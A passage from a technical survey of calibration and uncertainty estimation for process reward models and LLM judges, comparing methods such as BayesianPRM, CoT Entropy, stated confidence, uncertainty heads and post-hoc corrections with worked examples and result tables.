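Take three heads that score a prefix 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, with 8 successes in 16 rollouts, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0.5$.

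| Head's score | Starting weight | After the counts | After favouring low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.7 | 0.333 | 0.256 | 0.159 |
| 0.4 | 0.333 | 0.744 | 0.841 |
| **Weighted score** | **0.67** | **0.48** | **0.45** |

Getting 8 successes in 16 would be very unlikely under the head at 0.9, so the counts practically rule that head out. The shift towards low scores subtracts another 0.03.

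In use, a new prefix has no counts. Producing them would take 16 rollouts, and anyone who had those could use the success rate directly and skip the verifier. Qiao and colleagues therefore train a small belief network to predict the weights from the prefix's embedding and the heads' scores. It learns from the 20% of the data that the heads did not see. On their own training prefixes, the heads have partly fitted the noise in the counts and would look more reliable than they are. For each held-out prefix, the network minimises

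$$-\sum_{m} w_m\,\ell_m + \beta_1 \sum_m w_m \log(M w_m),$$

where $M$ is the number of heads and $\ell_m$ is the log-probability of the observed count under head $m$. The left-hand sum favours heads that explain the count, and the other favours equal weights. If the network could see the count, the minimum would be the weights given by Bayes' rule above.

The belief network does not receive the count as input, so the best it can do is use the average of $\ell_m$ over prefixes it cannot distinguish. That average depends on the counts only through the mean success rate of those prefixes. In effect, the belief network is another predictor of the success probability, trained on held-out data, whose output is a set of weights on the heads. Training on held-out data can correct overconfident heads, but only within limits, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and the highest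 head. If every head scores a prefix between 0.8 and 0.9 and its true success probability is 0.4, no weights can bring the score below 0.8.

The experiments set both temperatures to 0.05, much lower than in the example. Dividing by 0.05 makes 16 rollouts count as 320. With these temperatures, the example's head at 0.4 gets practically all the weight, and the final score is 0.40. Heads that differ by only a few hundredths still share the weight. In Qiao and colleagues' plot of five heads, one head dominates at $\beta_1 = 0.01$, and the weights are nearly equal at 0.1. Average best-of-16 accuracy was 55.4% at a $\beta_1$ of 0.001, 56.5% at both 0.01 and 0.05, and 55.6% at 0.1.

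The move towards low scores is meant to handle the change of policy, from the strong model that made the labels to the weaker one in use, but it uses no information about the new policy. When the heads differ only slightly, it lowers the score by about their weighted variance divided by $\beta_2$, much like the variance penalty that Yang and colleagues applied to reward models. With $\beta_2 = 0.05$, a standard deviation of 0.05 among the heads lowers the score by 0.05, and a standard deviation of 0.01 lowers it by 0.002. The adjustment therefore misses any overestimate that the heads share, including one caused by the change of policy. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it only corrects downwards and that the best $\beta_2$ differs between data sets. On the MMStar benchmark, 0.1 did better than 0.05.

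### Accuracy of the weighted scores

Qiao and colleagues compared BayesianPRM with a standard PRM and a BetaPRM they trained themselves, all built on InternVL3-8B. They took 1,000 prefixes from each of four benchmarks with images and measured each prefix's success rate with 16 rollouts from InternVL3-8B. The training labels came instead from models in the earlier InternVL2.5 series. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks. The Brier scores and the ECE compare predictions with the measured success rates.

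| Verifier | Brier score | Positive Brier score | ECE | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 0.209 | 0.195 | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 0.215 | 0.286 | 55.7% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 0.148 | 0.186 | 56.5% |

BayesianPRM has the lowest error on every benchmark, but all three verifiers are still poorly calibrated. Always predicting 0.5 would give a Brier score of at most 0.25, since the prediction is never off by more than 0.5, and BetaPRM's score is only slightly better than 0.25. A Brier score of 0.173 corresponds to a typical error of 0.42. Sampling noise in the 16 rollouts adds at most 0.016 to any of these scores. Most of the error comes from overestimates, which account for 85% of BayesianPRM's Brier score and over 90% of the others'.

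The differences in selection are smaller. Qiao and colleagues trained each verifier with three seeds, and the standard deviation of accuracy on a single benchmark was 0.5 to 1.5 points. If this variation is independent across benchmarks, the difference between two of the average accuracies has a standard error of about 0.4. BayesianPRM's lead of 1.5 points over the standard PRM is then more than three standard errors, its lead of 0.9 over BetaPRM is about two, and BetaPRM's lead of 0.7 over the standard PRM is less than two. A majority vote among the 16 answers, without a verifier, reached 54.3%.

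Both kinds of reweighting improved selection. Averaging the heads equally gave 55.4%, compared with 55.7% using only the belief network's weights, 55.9% using only the move towards low scores, and 56.5% using both. On steps that people had labelled correct or wrong, with a fixed threshold of 0.8 for every verifier, BayesianPRM had an F1 of 62.2, compared with 60.8 for BetaPRM and 59.8 for the standard PRM.

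The pattern held when Qwen3-VL-8B wrote the answers and did the rollouts. BayesianPRM had a Brier score of 0.221 and a best-of-16 accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 0.249 and 52.2% for the standard PRM and 0.264 and 52.4% for BetaPRM. A majority vote among Qwen3-VL-8B's answers matched the standard PRM's 52.2%.

In a further experiment, Qiao and colleagues relabelled the held-out 20% with rollouts from InternVL3-8B, the policy in use, and trained the belief network on the resulting counts. The Brier score fell from 0.173 to 0.123, while quantile regression reached 0.167 with the same data. Best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 56.5% to 56.8%. Much of the remaining error thus came from the change of policy, but reducing that error barely improved the choice among answers.

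None of these experiments tests an uncertainty estimate. BayesianPRM outputs one number per step and uses the uncertainty only to compute that number. A developer could report the spread of the heads' outputs under the final weights, but at a temperature of 0.05 that spread can be close to zero even when the heads disagree widely. The unweighted disagreement would be a better estimate, but it would need to be tested separately.

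### Better selection with worse calibration

BetaPRM chose better answers than the standard PRM in these experiments, although its scores were further from the measured success rates. Its lead in selection is within two standard errors, so part of this result may be chance. But its Brier score was worse with both policies, and Li and colleagues had also found that it chose better answers with four starting models, so the combination of better selection and less accurate scores deserves an explanation.

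A verifier can rank answers correctly even if it is poorly calibrated, for instance when it overrates all 16 answers to a question equally. The Brier score also depends only on the mean $\mu$. If Qiao and colleagues used BetaPRM's selection rule, which penalizes uncertain steps, then the concentration could improve the choice of answer without affecting calibration.

The losses may also matter. For a group of prefixes that the network cannot distinguish, cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals their average success rate, however the individual rates are distributed. The Beta-Binomial loss guarantees this only if the rates follow a Beta distribution. With other distributions, such as one where most prefixes are nearly certain to succeed and a few are nearly certain to fail, a mean somewhat different from the average can give a better overall fit. Neither paper tests this explanation.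 Training $\mu$ with cross-entropy and fitting only $\kappa$ with the Beta-Binomial loss would test it.

All of this evidence comes from problems with images and a single training set. The verifiers have 7 to 14 billion parameters and the policies about 8 billion, which is small by the standards of late 2026. Li and colleagues say they used problems with images because, to their knowledge, VisualPRM400K-v1.1 is the only public training set that reports the number of successful rollouts for each prefix. Neither design requires images, but a developer trying one on text has to generate new rollouts and store $K$ and $N$ for every step, because binary step labels cannot train either design.

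## Uncertainty in verifiers that write out their judgement

BetaPRM and BayesianPRM read a step and return numbers. Generative verifiers answer a question such as "Is the answer correct?" in words, and the probability of "Yes" is the score. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained one version that answers at once and another that first writes a rationale $v$, a passage that checks the solution. The second version's score is an average over $J$ sampled rationales:

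$$\bar r(x,y) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{i=1}^{J} p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i), \qquad v_i \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y).$$

The experiments used 32 rationales per solution. For one solution with an algebra mistake, a verifier that only outputs a score gave 0.827, while the average over written judgements was 0.438. *AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) still scores solutions in much the same way, by the probability of "True" after a written critique.

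### Why the final token understates doubt

A verifier that has just written "this line should end in −13" will almost certainly continue with "No". The probability of that token measures how well the verdict follows from the rationale, but gives little information about whether the rationale is right. Suppose 70% of a verifier's rationales find no mistake in a solution, 30% find one, and the verifier assigns 98% probability to the verdict that follows from each. A single judgement then gives a score of 0.98 or 0.02, either of which looks decisive, while the average over rationales is $0.7 \times 0.98 + 0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.69$.

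*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured this effect and called it sharpening. Language models rated answers from 1 to 9, and the paper reported the standard deviation of each model's probability distribution over the nine ratings, rescaled to 0–1. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the standard deviation was 0.103 when the model gave its rating immediately and 0.039 when it wrote an explanation first. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, explaining first lowered the standard deviation from 0.065 to 0.002.

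Newer models show the same problem. In *VERDI*, Qi, Dantsev and Sun (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against evidence and return its analysis and verdict in a structured format. Over 99% of the verdict tokens had a probability above 0.999. When used to detect wrong verdicts, that probability had an AUROC of 0.37 on news summaries, 0.52 on general factual claims and 0.51 on scientific claims. For three Qwen3.5 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.33 to 0.49, so the token probability was, if anything, higher on wrong verdicts.

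Probabilities that saturate near 1 can still rank verdicts, because 0.9995 is still below 0.99999. On a company's own test of whether generated text picked relevant skills, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.84. A developer has to check on labelled verdicts whether token probabilities are informative for a given task, and whether a higher probability means a verdict is more or less likely to be correct.

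Closed models often don't provide token probabilities. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Claude models have never returned them, Gemini stopped with version 3.0 Pro, and GPT-5.4 returns them only in some configurations. Qi and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 returns them only with reasoning turned off.

### Entropy over sampled rationales

Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, turn the average over rationales into an uncertainty estimate for single steps, which they call CoT Entropy (CoT stands for chain of thought). The judge reads a prefix $c$, writes a rationale and says whether the latest step contains an error. Let $E = 1$ mean that it does. With $J$ sampled rationales,

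$$\bar p = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{i=1}^{J} p_\theta(E=1 \mid c, v_i), \qquad \text{CoTE} = -\bar p \log \bar p - (1-\bar p)\log(1-\bar p).$$

The entropy is 0 when $\bar p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 0.69 at $\bar p = 0.5$. A simpler version replaces $\bar p$ with the share of judgements that report an error, so it works without token probabilities. The table compares the two versions for ten sampled judgements of one step.

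| Probability of "error" in the ten judgements | $\bar p$ | CoT Entropy | Entropy from counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0.02, three at 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Seven at 0.02, three at 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Ten at 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same seven-to-three split, but only the full version reflects that the three dissenting verdicts in the second row were close calls.

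Ye and colleagues tested the method on 150 questions from PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions in which people had marked each step. The solutions had 1,152 steps, of which 129 contained errors. The judge was Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, prompted without further training. They took the verdict from one judgement at a temperature of 0.1, which makes sampling nearly deterministic, and calculated the entropy from ten judgements at a temperature of 1.0.

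The baselines used the same number of samples. Naive entropy averages the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the judgements, so it mixes doubt about the verdict with variety in wording. P(True) gives the judge its verdict alongside the ten alternatives and prompts it to assess whether the verdict is true. The embedding methods measure how similar the ten texts are, using a separate model (MiniLM or NV-Embed) to represent their meaning. The last column gives the area under the curve that plots F1 on the retained steps against the share of steps retained, from 30% to 100%.

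| Method | AUROC | Area under F1 curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.521 | 0.279 |
| Naive entropy | 0.408 | 0.265 |
| P(True) | 0.329 | 0.302 |
| Embeddings, MiniLM | 0.661 | 0.304 |
| Embeddings, NV-Embed | 0.616 | 0.330 |
| CoT Entropy | 0.680 | 0.348 |

CoT Entropy scores best on both measures, and the version based on counts does worse. Dividing the areas by 0.7, the width of the range, gives an average F1 of 0.50 for CoT Entropy and 0.40 for random rejection. The lead in AUROC is less clear, because reversing the sign of P(True) would give it an AUROC of 0.671, which makes that baseline almost as informative. The baselines also don't include the entropy of a verdict given without a rationale, which needs only one short pass.

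The judge's verdicts were right on 77.4% of steps, with an F1 of 0.400 for finding errors. These figures imply about 260 wrong verdicts, of which about 220 were false alarms on correct steps and about 40 were missed errors. The AUROC therefore mostly reflects how well the entropy identifies false alarms. But missed errors harm best-of-N selection more, because they produce scores that are too high.

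Ye and colleagues also split the entropy into an aleatoric part, which is the average entropy of the individual judgements, and an epistemic part, which is the remainder. In the first row of the worked case, these are 0.10 and 0.52. In their test, the epistemic part detected wrong verdicts almost as well as the total entropy did. They conclude that most of the detected errors come from gaps in the model's knowledge and few from noisy labels. Sharpening is a simpler explanation, since a rationale leaves each verdict nearly certain and so makes the aleatoric part small whatever caused the error. "Epistemic" here also refers to variation among the rationales of one fixed model, which changes with the sampling temperature, whereas the variation in an ensemble comes from differences in the parameters.

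### Asking the judge for its confidence

A developer can also ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and needs no extra samples. Hsiao tested it on 2,700 examples from AggreFact, where the judge decides whether a source supports a text. The plain prompt asked for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. The extended prompt also told the judge that it had been overconfident in the past and that it should argue both sides before deciding. The table gives the calibration error, computed with bins of equal size, for three older and three newer models.

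| Judge | Plain prompt | Extended prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.2% |

The newer GPT and Claude models were worse calibrated than the older ones with either prompt, although their verdicts were about as accurate. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tests stated confidence on multiple-choice questions, also found that newer models are not always better calibrated. The newest model in Hsiao's comparison dates from March 2026, so its figures may not hold for later releases.

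Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning. Arguing both sides on its own changed the calibration error by at most 0.2 points on average. The warning is the same for every input, so it may just lower confidence everywhere, like temperature scaling.

Hsiao reports one advantage of stated confidence over token probabilities. On SummEval, a set of summaries rated by experts, stated confidence from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 remained more reliable than token-based scores on criteria where the experts disagreed. The comparison was possible only with GPT models.

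Calibration also varies by subject area. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, asked 13 judges for the probability that an answer was correct in eight areas, including mathematics, code and summarisation. The eight main judges, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters, had an average Brier score of 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. A correction fitted in one area made the estimates worse in 34% of transfers to another, compared with 9% for a temperature fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new area. Each area had only 40 questions, so the individual results are noisy.

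Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared a judge's stated confidence with the agreement among ten verdicts and with a linear probe. The probe is a linear function of the judge's internal state at its last token, trained on labelled verdicts to predict whether a verdict is right. The table shows results for two judges on JudgeBench, which pairs correct with incorrect answers and was not part of the probe's training data. Semantic entropy is the entropy over groups of samples that share a meaning. A dash means the comparison did not include that measure.

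| Signal | ECE, Llama 70B | ECE, Qwen 32B | AUROC, Llama 70B | AUROC, Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | – | – | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Stated confidence | 0.145 | 0.107 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Agreement of ten verdicts | 0.224 | 0.198 | – | – |
| Semantic entropy | – | – | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Linear probe | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Estimating confidence from ten verdicts worked less well than asking the judge to state its confidence, and took about ten times the compute. The probe roughly halved the calibration error but hardly improved the ranking of mistakes. A developer could use it to estimate how often the Llama judge was wrong, but with an AUROC of 0.58 it was little help in deciding which verdicts to distrust. On RewardBench, where the judges were more accurate, the probe was underconfident and less well calibrated than stated confidence.

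### When every judgement repeats the mistake

Suppose a step contains an error and all ten judgements miss it, each giving "error" a probability of 0.02. The entropy is 0.10, the same as for a sound step that all ten approve with the same probability. Further samples would only measure $\bar p$ more precisely. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, possibly in different words, in all of 15 further samples. Any estimate based on disagreement among those samples treats the answer as certain. Ten samples can also miss real disagreement. If one in ten rationales would reach the other verdict, ten judgements are unanimous 35% of the time.

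*VERDI* looks for contradictions inside a single judgement instead. It measures, for example, what share of the intermediate conclusions support the verdict, and combines several such features in a small model trained on labelled verdicts. On 500 factual claims from the FEVER data set, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.58 for a method that samples five judgements. On news summaries, the figures were 0.67 and 0.65. Part of the lead may come from the labels, which the sampling method did not use. However, in 59% of the judge's errors on FEVER, at least four fifths of the intermediate conclusions supported the wrong verdict.

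Qi and colleagues write that no signal computed after the judgement can detect such errors. That holds for signals taken from the judgement alone, but a check that uses different information could still find them. A second language model may miss them too, because *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised judging models and general language models tend to be wrong in the same places. On a set of essays, one specialised judge's confidence was also almost unrelated to the size of its error (rank correlation −0.03 over 1,548 pairs).

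*AgentV-RL* argues that verifiers that write out their judgement are easily misled by plausible wrong solutions because language models learn mostly from correct ones. Its verifier checks a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer, and can run Python code to get evidence from outside the text. In best-of-128 selection on 500 competition problems, it reached 79.0% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for an untrained judge from the same Qwen3-4B family. The experiment measures how well the verifier chooses solutions, but does not show whether its confidence became more informative.

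### Heads that read the generator's internal states

The signals so far describe the uncertainty of the model that judges a solution, whereas *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) estimates the uncertainty of the model that wrote it (the policy). Its uncertainty head is a small network with 9.8 million parameters, attached to the frozen policy. For each token of a step, the head takes as input the policy's attention to the preceding one to three tokens and the scores the policy gives to the most likely next tokens. A small transformer processes these features, averages them over the step and outputs the probability that the step is wrong.

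Training needs step labels but no rollouts. The policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems. A judge model, given the correct final answer, then labelled every step. The judge was DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, in one version and Qwen3-8B itself in the other.

Ni and colleagues compared the heads with PRMs on finding wrong steps in mathematics and in two domains the heads were not trained on, planning and question answering. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, averaged over the data sets in each domain. Random scores would give an area roughly equal to the share of steps that are wrong.

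| Method | Parameters | Mathematics | Planning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | – | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek | 8 billion | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 7 billion | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Head, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 9.8 million | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Head, labels from the policy | 9.8 million | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.40 |

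The heads do worse than the best PRM in mathematics, slightly better in planning and match it in question answering, where a different PRM does best. This is a strong result for a network more than 700 times smaller, although the head also depends on the policy's computation. Sampling ten alternative steps and measuring their entropy did little better than chance.

The comparison favours the heads because they learned from solutions by Qwen3-8B, the policy under test, while the PRMs learned from other models' solutions. The baselines include no text-only verifier trained on the same 32,000 solutions, so it is unclear how much the internal states add. DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the test steps, which could have helped the head trained on its labels. But the head trained on the policy's labels did about as well, so this effect is probably small.

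Better detection of wrong steps improved best-of-N accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy over the eight data sets was 59.8% for a single answer, 62.8% when the better head selected the answer, and 61.5% when the best PRM did. Choosing the solution the policy rated most probable reached 62.7% without any training, and choosing the one with the fewest steps reached 61.9%.

A head of this kind does not measure the uncertainty of a PRM's score. If a PRM gives a step 0.9 and the head flags it, the two disagree about the step, but the head has no access to what the PRM learned. The head is itself a learned verifier and can be wrong on unfamiliar inputs. It can also miss a confident mistake by the policy if the policy's internal states look like those of a correct step. The head was trained on one policy's states, so a developer who trains that policy further has to check the head again and may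 have to retrain it.

The scores of a head and a PRM contain different information. Ni and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to both scores, using 200 questions. With the PRM that did best on the MATH data set, the area under the precision–recall curve rose from 0.586 to 0.613 on MATH and from 0.301 to 0.318 on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate proofs.

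## Correcting step scores with held-out rollouts

A developer can also leave a trained PRM unchanged and learn a correction for its scores, which is called post-hoc calibration. The corrected scores estimate how likely one chosen policy is to succeed, so the correction can remove the overestimates that appear when a weak policy replaces the strong one used to generate the training labels.

The developer chooses a policy and has it generate fresh solutions to questions with known answers, then cuts the solutions into prefixes and rolls out each prefix several times. The difference between the PRM's score for a prefix and the measured success rate is the error to correct. To correct it, the developer fits a function that maps scores to success rates, then tests it on questions not used in the fit. The data should be split by question, because prefixes from the same question share its difficulty,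 and splitting by prefix would put near-duplicates in both the fitting and test sets.

Park and colleagues used 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. They had six policies each write eight solutions to every question, and ran eight rollouts from every prefix of each solution. At 20 steps per solution, that is 640,000 rollouts per policy.

### One curve for every prefix

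The simplest corrections use only the score. For a PRM that classifies steps as "good" or "bad", with raw outputs $z_1$ and $z_0$, temperature scaling with a constant $T$ gives the corrected score $\sigma((z_1 - z_0)/T)$. A large $T$ pulls every score towards 0.5, but no positive $T$ moves a score past 0.5. If prefixes with a score of 0.9 succeed only 10% of the time, temperature scaling can at best lower their score to nearly 0.5. Platt scaling also adds a constant shift, so it can move scores past 0.5.

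Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function that comes closest to the success rates. Suppose four equally large groups of prefixes have scores of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and success rates of 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6. The middle two success rates are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the corrected scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. Histogram binning divides the range of scores into equal intervals and replaces each score with the success rate in its interval. With one group per interval, it would keep 0.4 and 0.2, so prefixes with a raw score of 0.7 would get a lower corrected score than those with 0.5. Of these methods, only temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive slope) preserve the original ranking.

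For reward models, the same methods apply to the difference between two scores. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains a reward model for robots, does this and reports a calibration error of 0.043 with temperature scaling and 0.001 with isotonic regression. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that isotonic regression, the more flexible method, needs more validation data to avoid overfitting.

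One calibration curve can be enough when the verifier's errors are all the same kind. *EviGen* (2026) trains a step verifier for clinical rationales, the written reasoning behind a medical conclusion. The verifier separated correct steps from corrupted ones with an AUROC of 0.978, so only the scale of its scores was wrong. Platt scaling cut its calibration error from 0.780 to 0.028.

A shared curve fails when the same score corresponds to different success rates on different problems. Suppose a PRM gives 0.8 to a group of algebra prefixes that succeed 80% of the time and to an equally large group of competition geometry prefixes that succeed 20% of the time. Any function of the score alone must give both groups the same value. The best choice is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.3 for each group, and more rollouts would not reduce this error. On a test with only competition geometry, every corrected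 score would be 0.3 too high. Park and colleagues found this pattern with all three standard methods. The methods often worked for weak policies such as Llama-3.2-1B, which the PRM overrates almost everywhere, but typically failed on problems harder than those used for the fit.

### Quantile regression on the prefix

Park and colleagues therefore let the correction depend on the prefix. They replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate, and trained it together with small LoRA adapters in every fourth layer. All three outputs start at the PRM's original score. The original weights stay frozen, so a system can still rank answers by the old score and use the new outputs where it needs a probability.

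For a measured success rate $\tilde p$ and outputs $\hat r^{(\beta)}$, the quantile loss is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{\beta \in \{0.1,\,0.5,\,0.9\}} \Big[\beta\,\max\big(0,\ \tilde p - \hat r^{(\beta)}\big) + (1-\beta)\,\max\big(0,\ \hat r^{(\beta)} - \tilde p\big)\Big].$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss for an output that is too high is nine times the loss for one that is too low by the same amount. Let $F$ be the share of success rates below the output. Raising the output slightly increases the loss at a rate of $1-\beta$ for each success rate below it and reduces the loss at a rate of $\beta$ for each one above it. The loss is lowest when these effects balance, so $(1-\beta)F = \beta(1-F)$, which gives $F = \beta$. The best output for $\beta = 0.1$ therefore has 10% of the success rates below it.

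The table gives the Brier score of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after the correction, with the 50% output as the prediction. The MATH500 test questions are of the same kind as the calibration questions. The 60 AIME questions are from the 2024 and 2025 exams of a harder American competition, and none were used to fit the correction. The R1 policies are small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

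| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after | AIME, upper limit for a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.194 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.205 | 0.121 | 0.227 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.154 | 0.127 | 0.330 | 0.073 | 0.085 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.101 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.072 | 0.081 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.161 | 0.089 | 0.385 | 0.078 | 0.072 |
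| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.414 | 0.069 | 0.121 |

The error falls in all twelve cases, and by far the most on AIME. But much of the AIME gain doesn't require distinguishing better prefixes from worse ones. Park and colleagues warn that a constant prediction can do well on ECE. When nearly every attempt fails, a constant low prediction also gets a good Brier score.

The last column estimates the Brier score of a constant prediction. If the average success rate is $m$, always predicting $m$ gives a score of $m(1-m)$ when every prefix's success rate is 0 or 1, and less otherwise. The column uses each policy's accuracy on single attempts for $m$, which should be close to the average over its prefixes. On that assumption, a constant would have beaten the corrected PRM for Llama-3.1-8B and, narrowly, for R1-Llama-8B. For R1-Qwen-7B, the corrected PRM's 0.069 is well below the constant's upper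 limit of 0.121, but the constant's actual score may also be well below that limit. The fall from 0.414 to 0.069 shows that the correction removed a large overestimate on unfamiliar problems. Reporting the best constant's score would help to establish whether the corrected PRM can also pick out the few AIME prefixes that will succeed.

The corrected scores also depend on what the PRM has learned. Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other PRMs, ReasonEval and Math-Shepherd. The Qwen PRM was poorly calibrated before correction but better calibrated than the other two afterward.

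### The epistemic part of a quantile interval

The distance between the 10% and 90% outputs only partly reflects the verifier's epistemic uncertainty, because it also includes sampling noise in the labels. Suppose a prefix has a success probability of exactly 0.5 and the network has learned this perfectly. Eight rollouts give at most one success 4% of the time and at most two 14% of the time, so the 10% quantile of the measured rate is 2/8, or 0.25. By symmetry, the 90% quantile is 0.75. The interval covers half the scale, and all of its width comes from sampling noise. With 64 rollouts per prefix, it would shrink to between 0.42 and 0.58.

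The epistemic part is the extra width caused by real differences in success probability between prefixes that the network cannot distinguish. BetaPRM's concentration describes the same variation.

The interval does not show how much the quantiles would change with another sample of 500 questions, and they could change a lot on unfamiliar inputs. Qiao and colleagues therefore treat quantile regression as a remedy for the change of policy, not for the verifier's own error. A developer who wants to address both could fit several corrections to resampled questions and measure how much their quantiles differ.

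### Optimal transport

Separately predicted quantiles can cross, so that the predicted 10% quantile for some prefix is higher than the 50% quantile. They are also chosen before training, so a system that later needs another one, such as the 25% quantile, has to be retrained. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids both problems with optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement of probability.

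For single numbers, the transport plan that minimizes total squared distance preserves their order. If scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 have to become success rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, then 0.7 maps to 0.1, 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.8. The plan therefore matches each quantile of the scores to the same quantile of the success rates, so learning it means learning the whole quantile function. Ma and colleagues train a network that takes the PRM's hidden state for a prefix and outputs such a plan. The plan is the gradient of a function that is convex by construction, so it can't decrease and the quantiles can't cross.

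They compared this with a quantile regression that predicts 11 levels from the same hidden states. The table shows the change in Brier score on AIME relative to the uncorrected PRM, averaged over the same six policies (lower is better).

| PRM | Optimal transport | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | −66% | −47% |
| ReasonEval-7B | −44% | −36% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | +52% | +62% |

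Both corrections made Math-Shepherd's scores much worse. With R1-Qwen-7B as the policy, the Brier score rose from 0.172 to 0.466 under optimal transport. Ma and colleagues say that their method can't recover useful estimates from a PRM with unreliable signals and that it is sensitive to shifts between training and test problems. A developer who checked the correction only on familiar problems could easily have missed this failure. The paper's MATH500 results would not have shown its full extent, because they include the questions used for training.

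The advantage over quantile regression is less certain than it appears in the table. Park and colleagues fine-tuned adapters inside the PRM, whereas the baseline here is a single linear layer on frozen hidden states. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME with the Qwen PRM, this baseline scored 0.301, compared with 0.069 for the version with adapters. The two papers also report different scores for the uncorrected PRM, 0.716 and 0.414, so their set-ups must differ in other ways. The optimal-transport method also had an advantage in how it was scored, because its prediction was the mean of the distribution, which minimizes the expected Brier score, while the baseline's was the median.

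### Choosing the number of samples

Corrected scores let a system spend more samples on hard questions than on easy ones. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, all $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. At least one succeeds with probability $C$ or more when

$$1-(1-p)^N \ge C, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad N \ge \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $C = 0.99$, a success probability of 0.5 requires 7 samples and one of 0.1 requires 44. With that many samples, at least one is correct with probability at least $C$, but the verifier may still choose a wrong one.

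In Park and colleagues' instance-adaptive sampling, the corrected PRM scores the question before the policy has written anything, and the formula turns the score into a number of samples, up to 64. The original PRM then chooses among the answers. They set $C = 0.99$ and used the 10% quantile as the estimate, so that it would be too low more often than too high. With these settings, any estimate below 0.07 gets the full 64 samples.

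Without the correction, the PRM was so confident that the rule allowed only about one sample per MATH500 question for every policy. Accuracy was then no better than with a single attempt. The results with the corrected PRM are below.

| Policy | MATH500, 64 samples | MATH500, adaptive | Share of samples used | AIME, 64 samples | AIME, adaptive | Share of samples used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
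| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6% | 46.2% | 64% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4% | 62.2% | 36% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 97% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 76.6% | 75.4% | 25% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.4% | 83.7% | 23% | 11.7% | 18.9% | 91% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 34% | 18.3% | 12.2% | 97% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4% | 85.7% | 31% | 26.7% | 18.0% | 96% |

On MATH500, adaptive sampling uses a third to three quarters fewer samples and lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. The comparison with 64 samples overstates the method's benefit, because always drawing 15 samples would use about as many as the adaptive rule does for Qwen-2.5-7B and might come similarly close to 85.4% accuracy.

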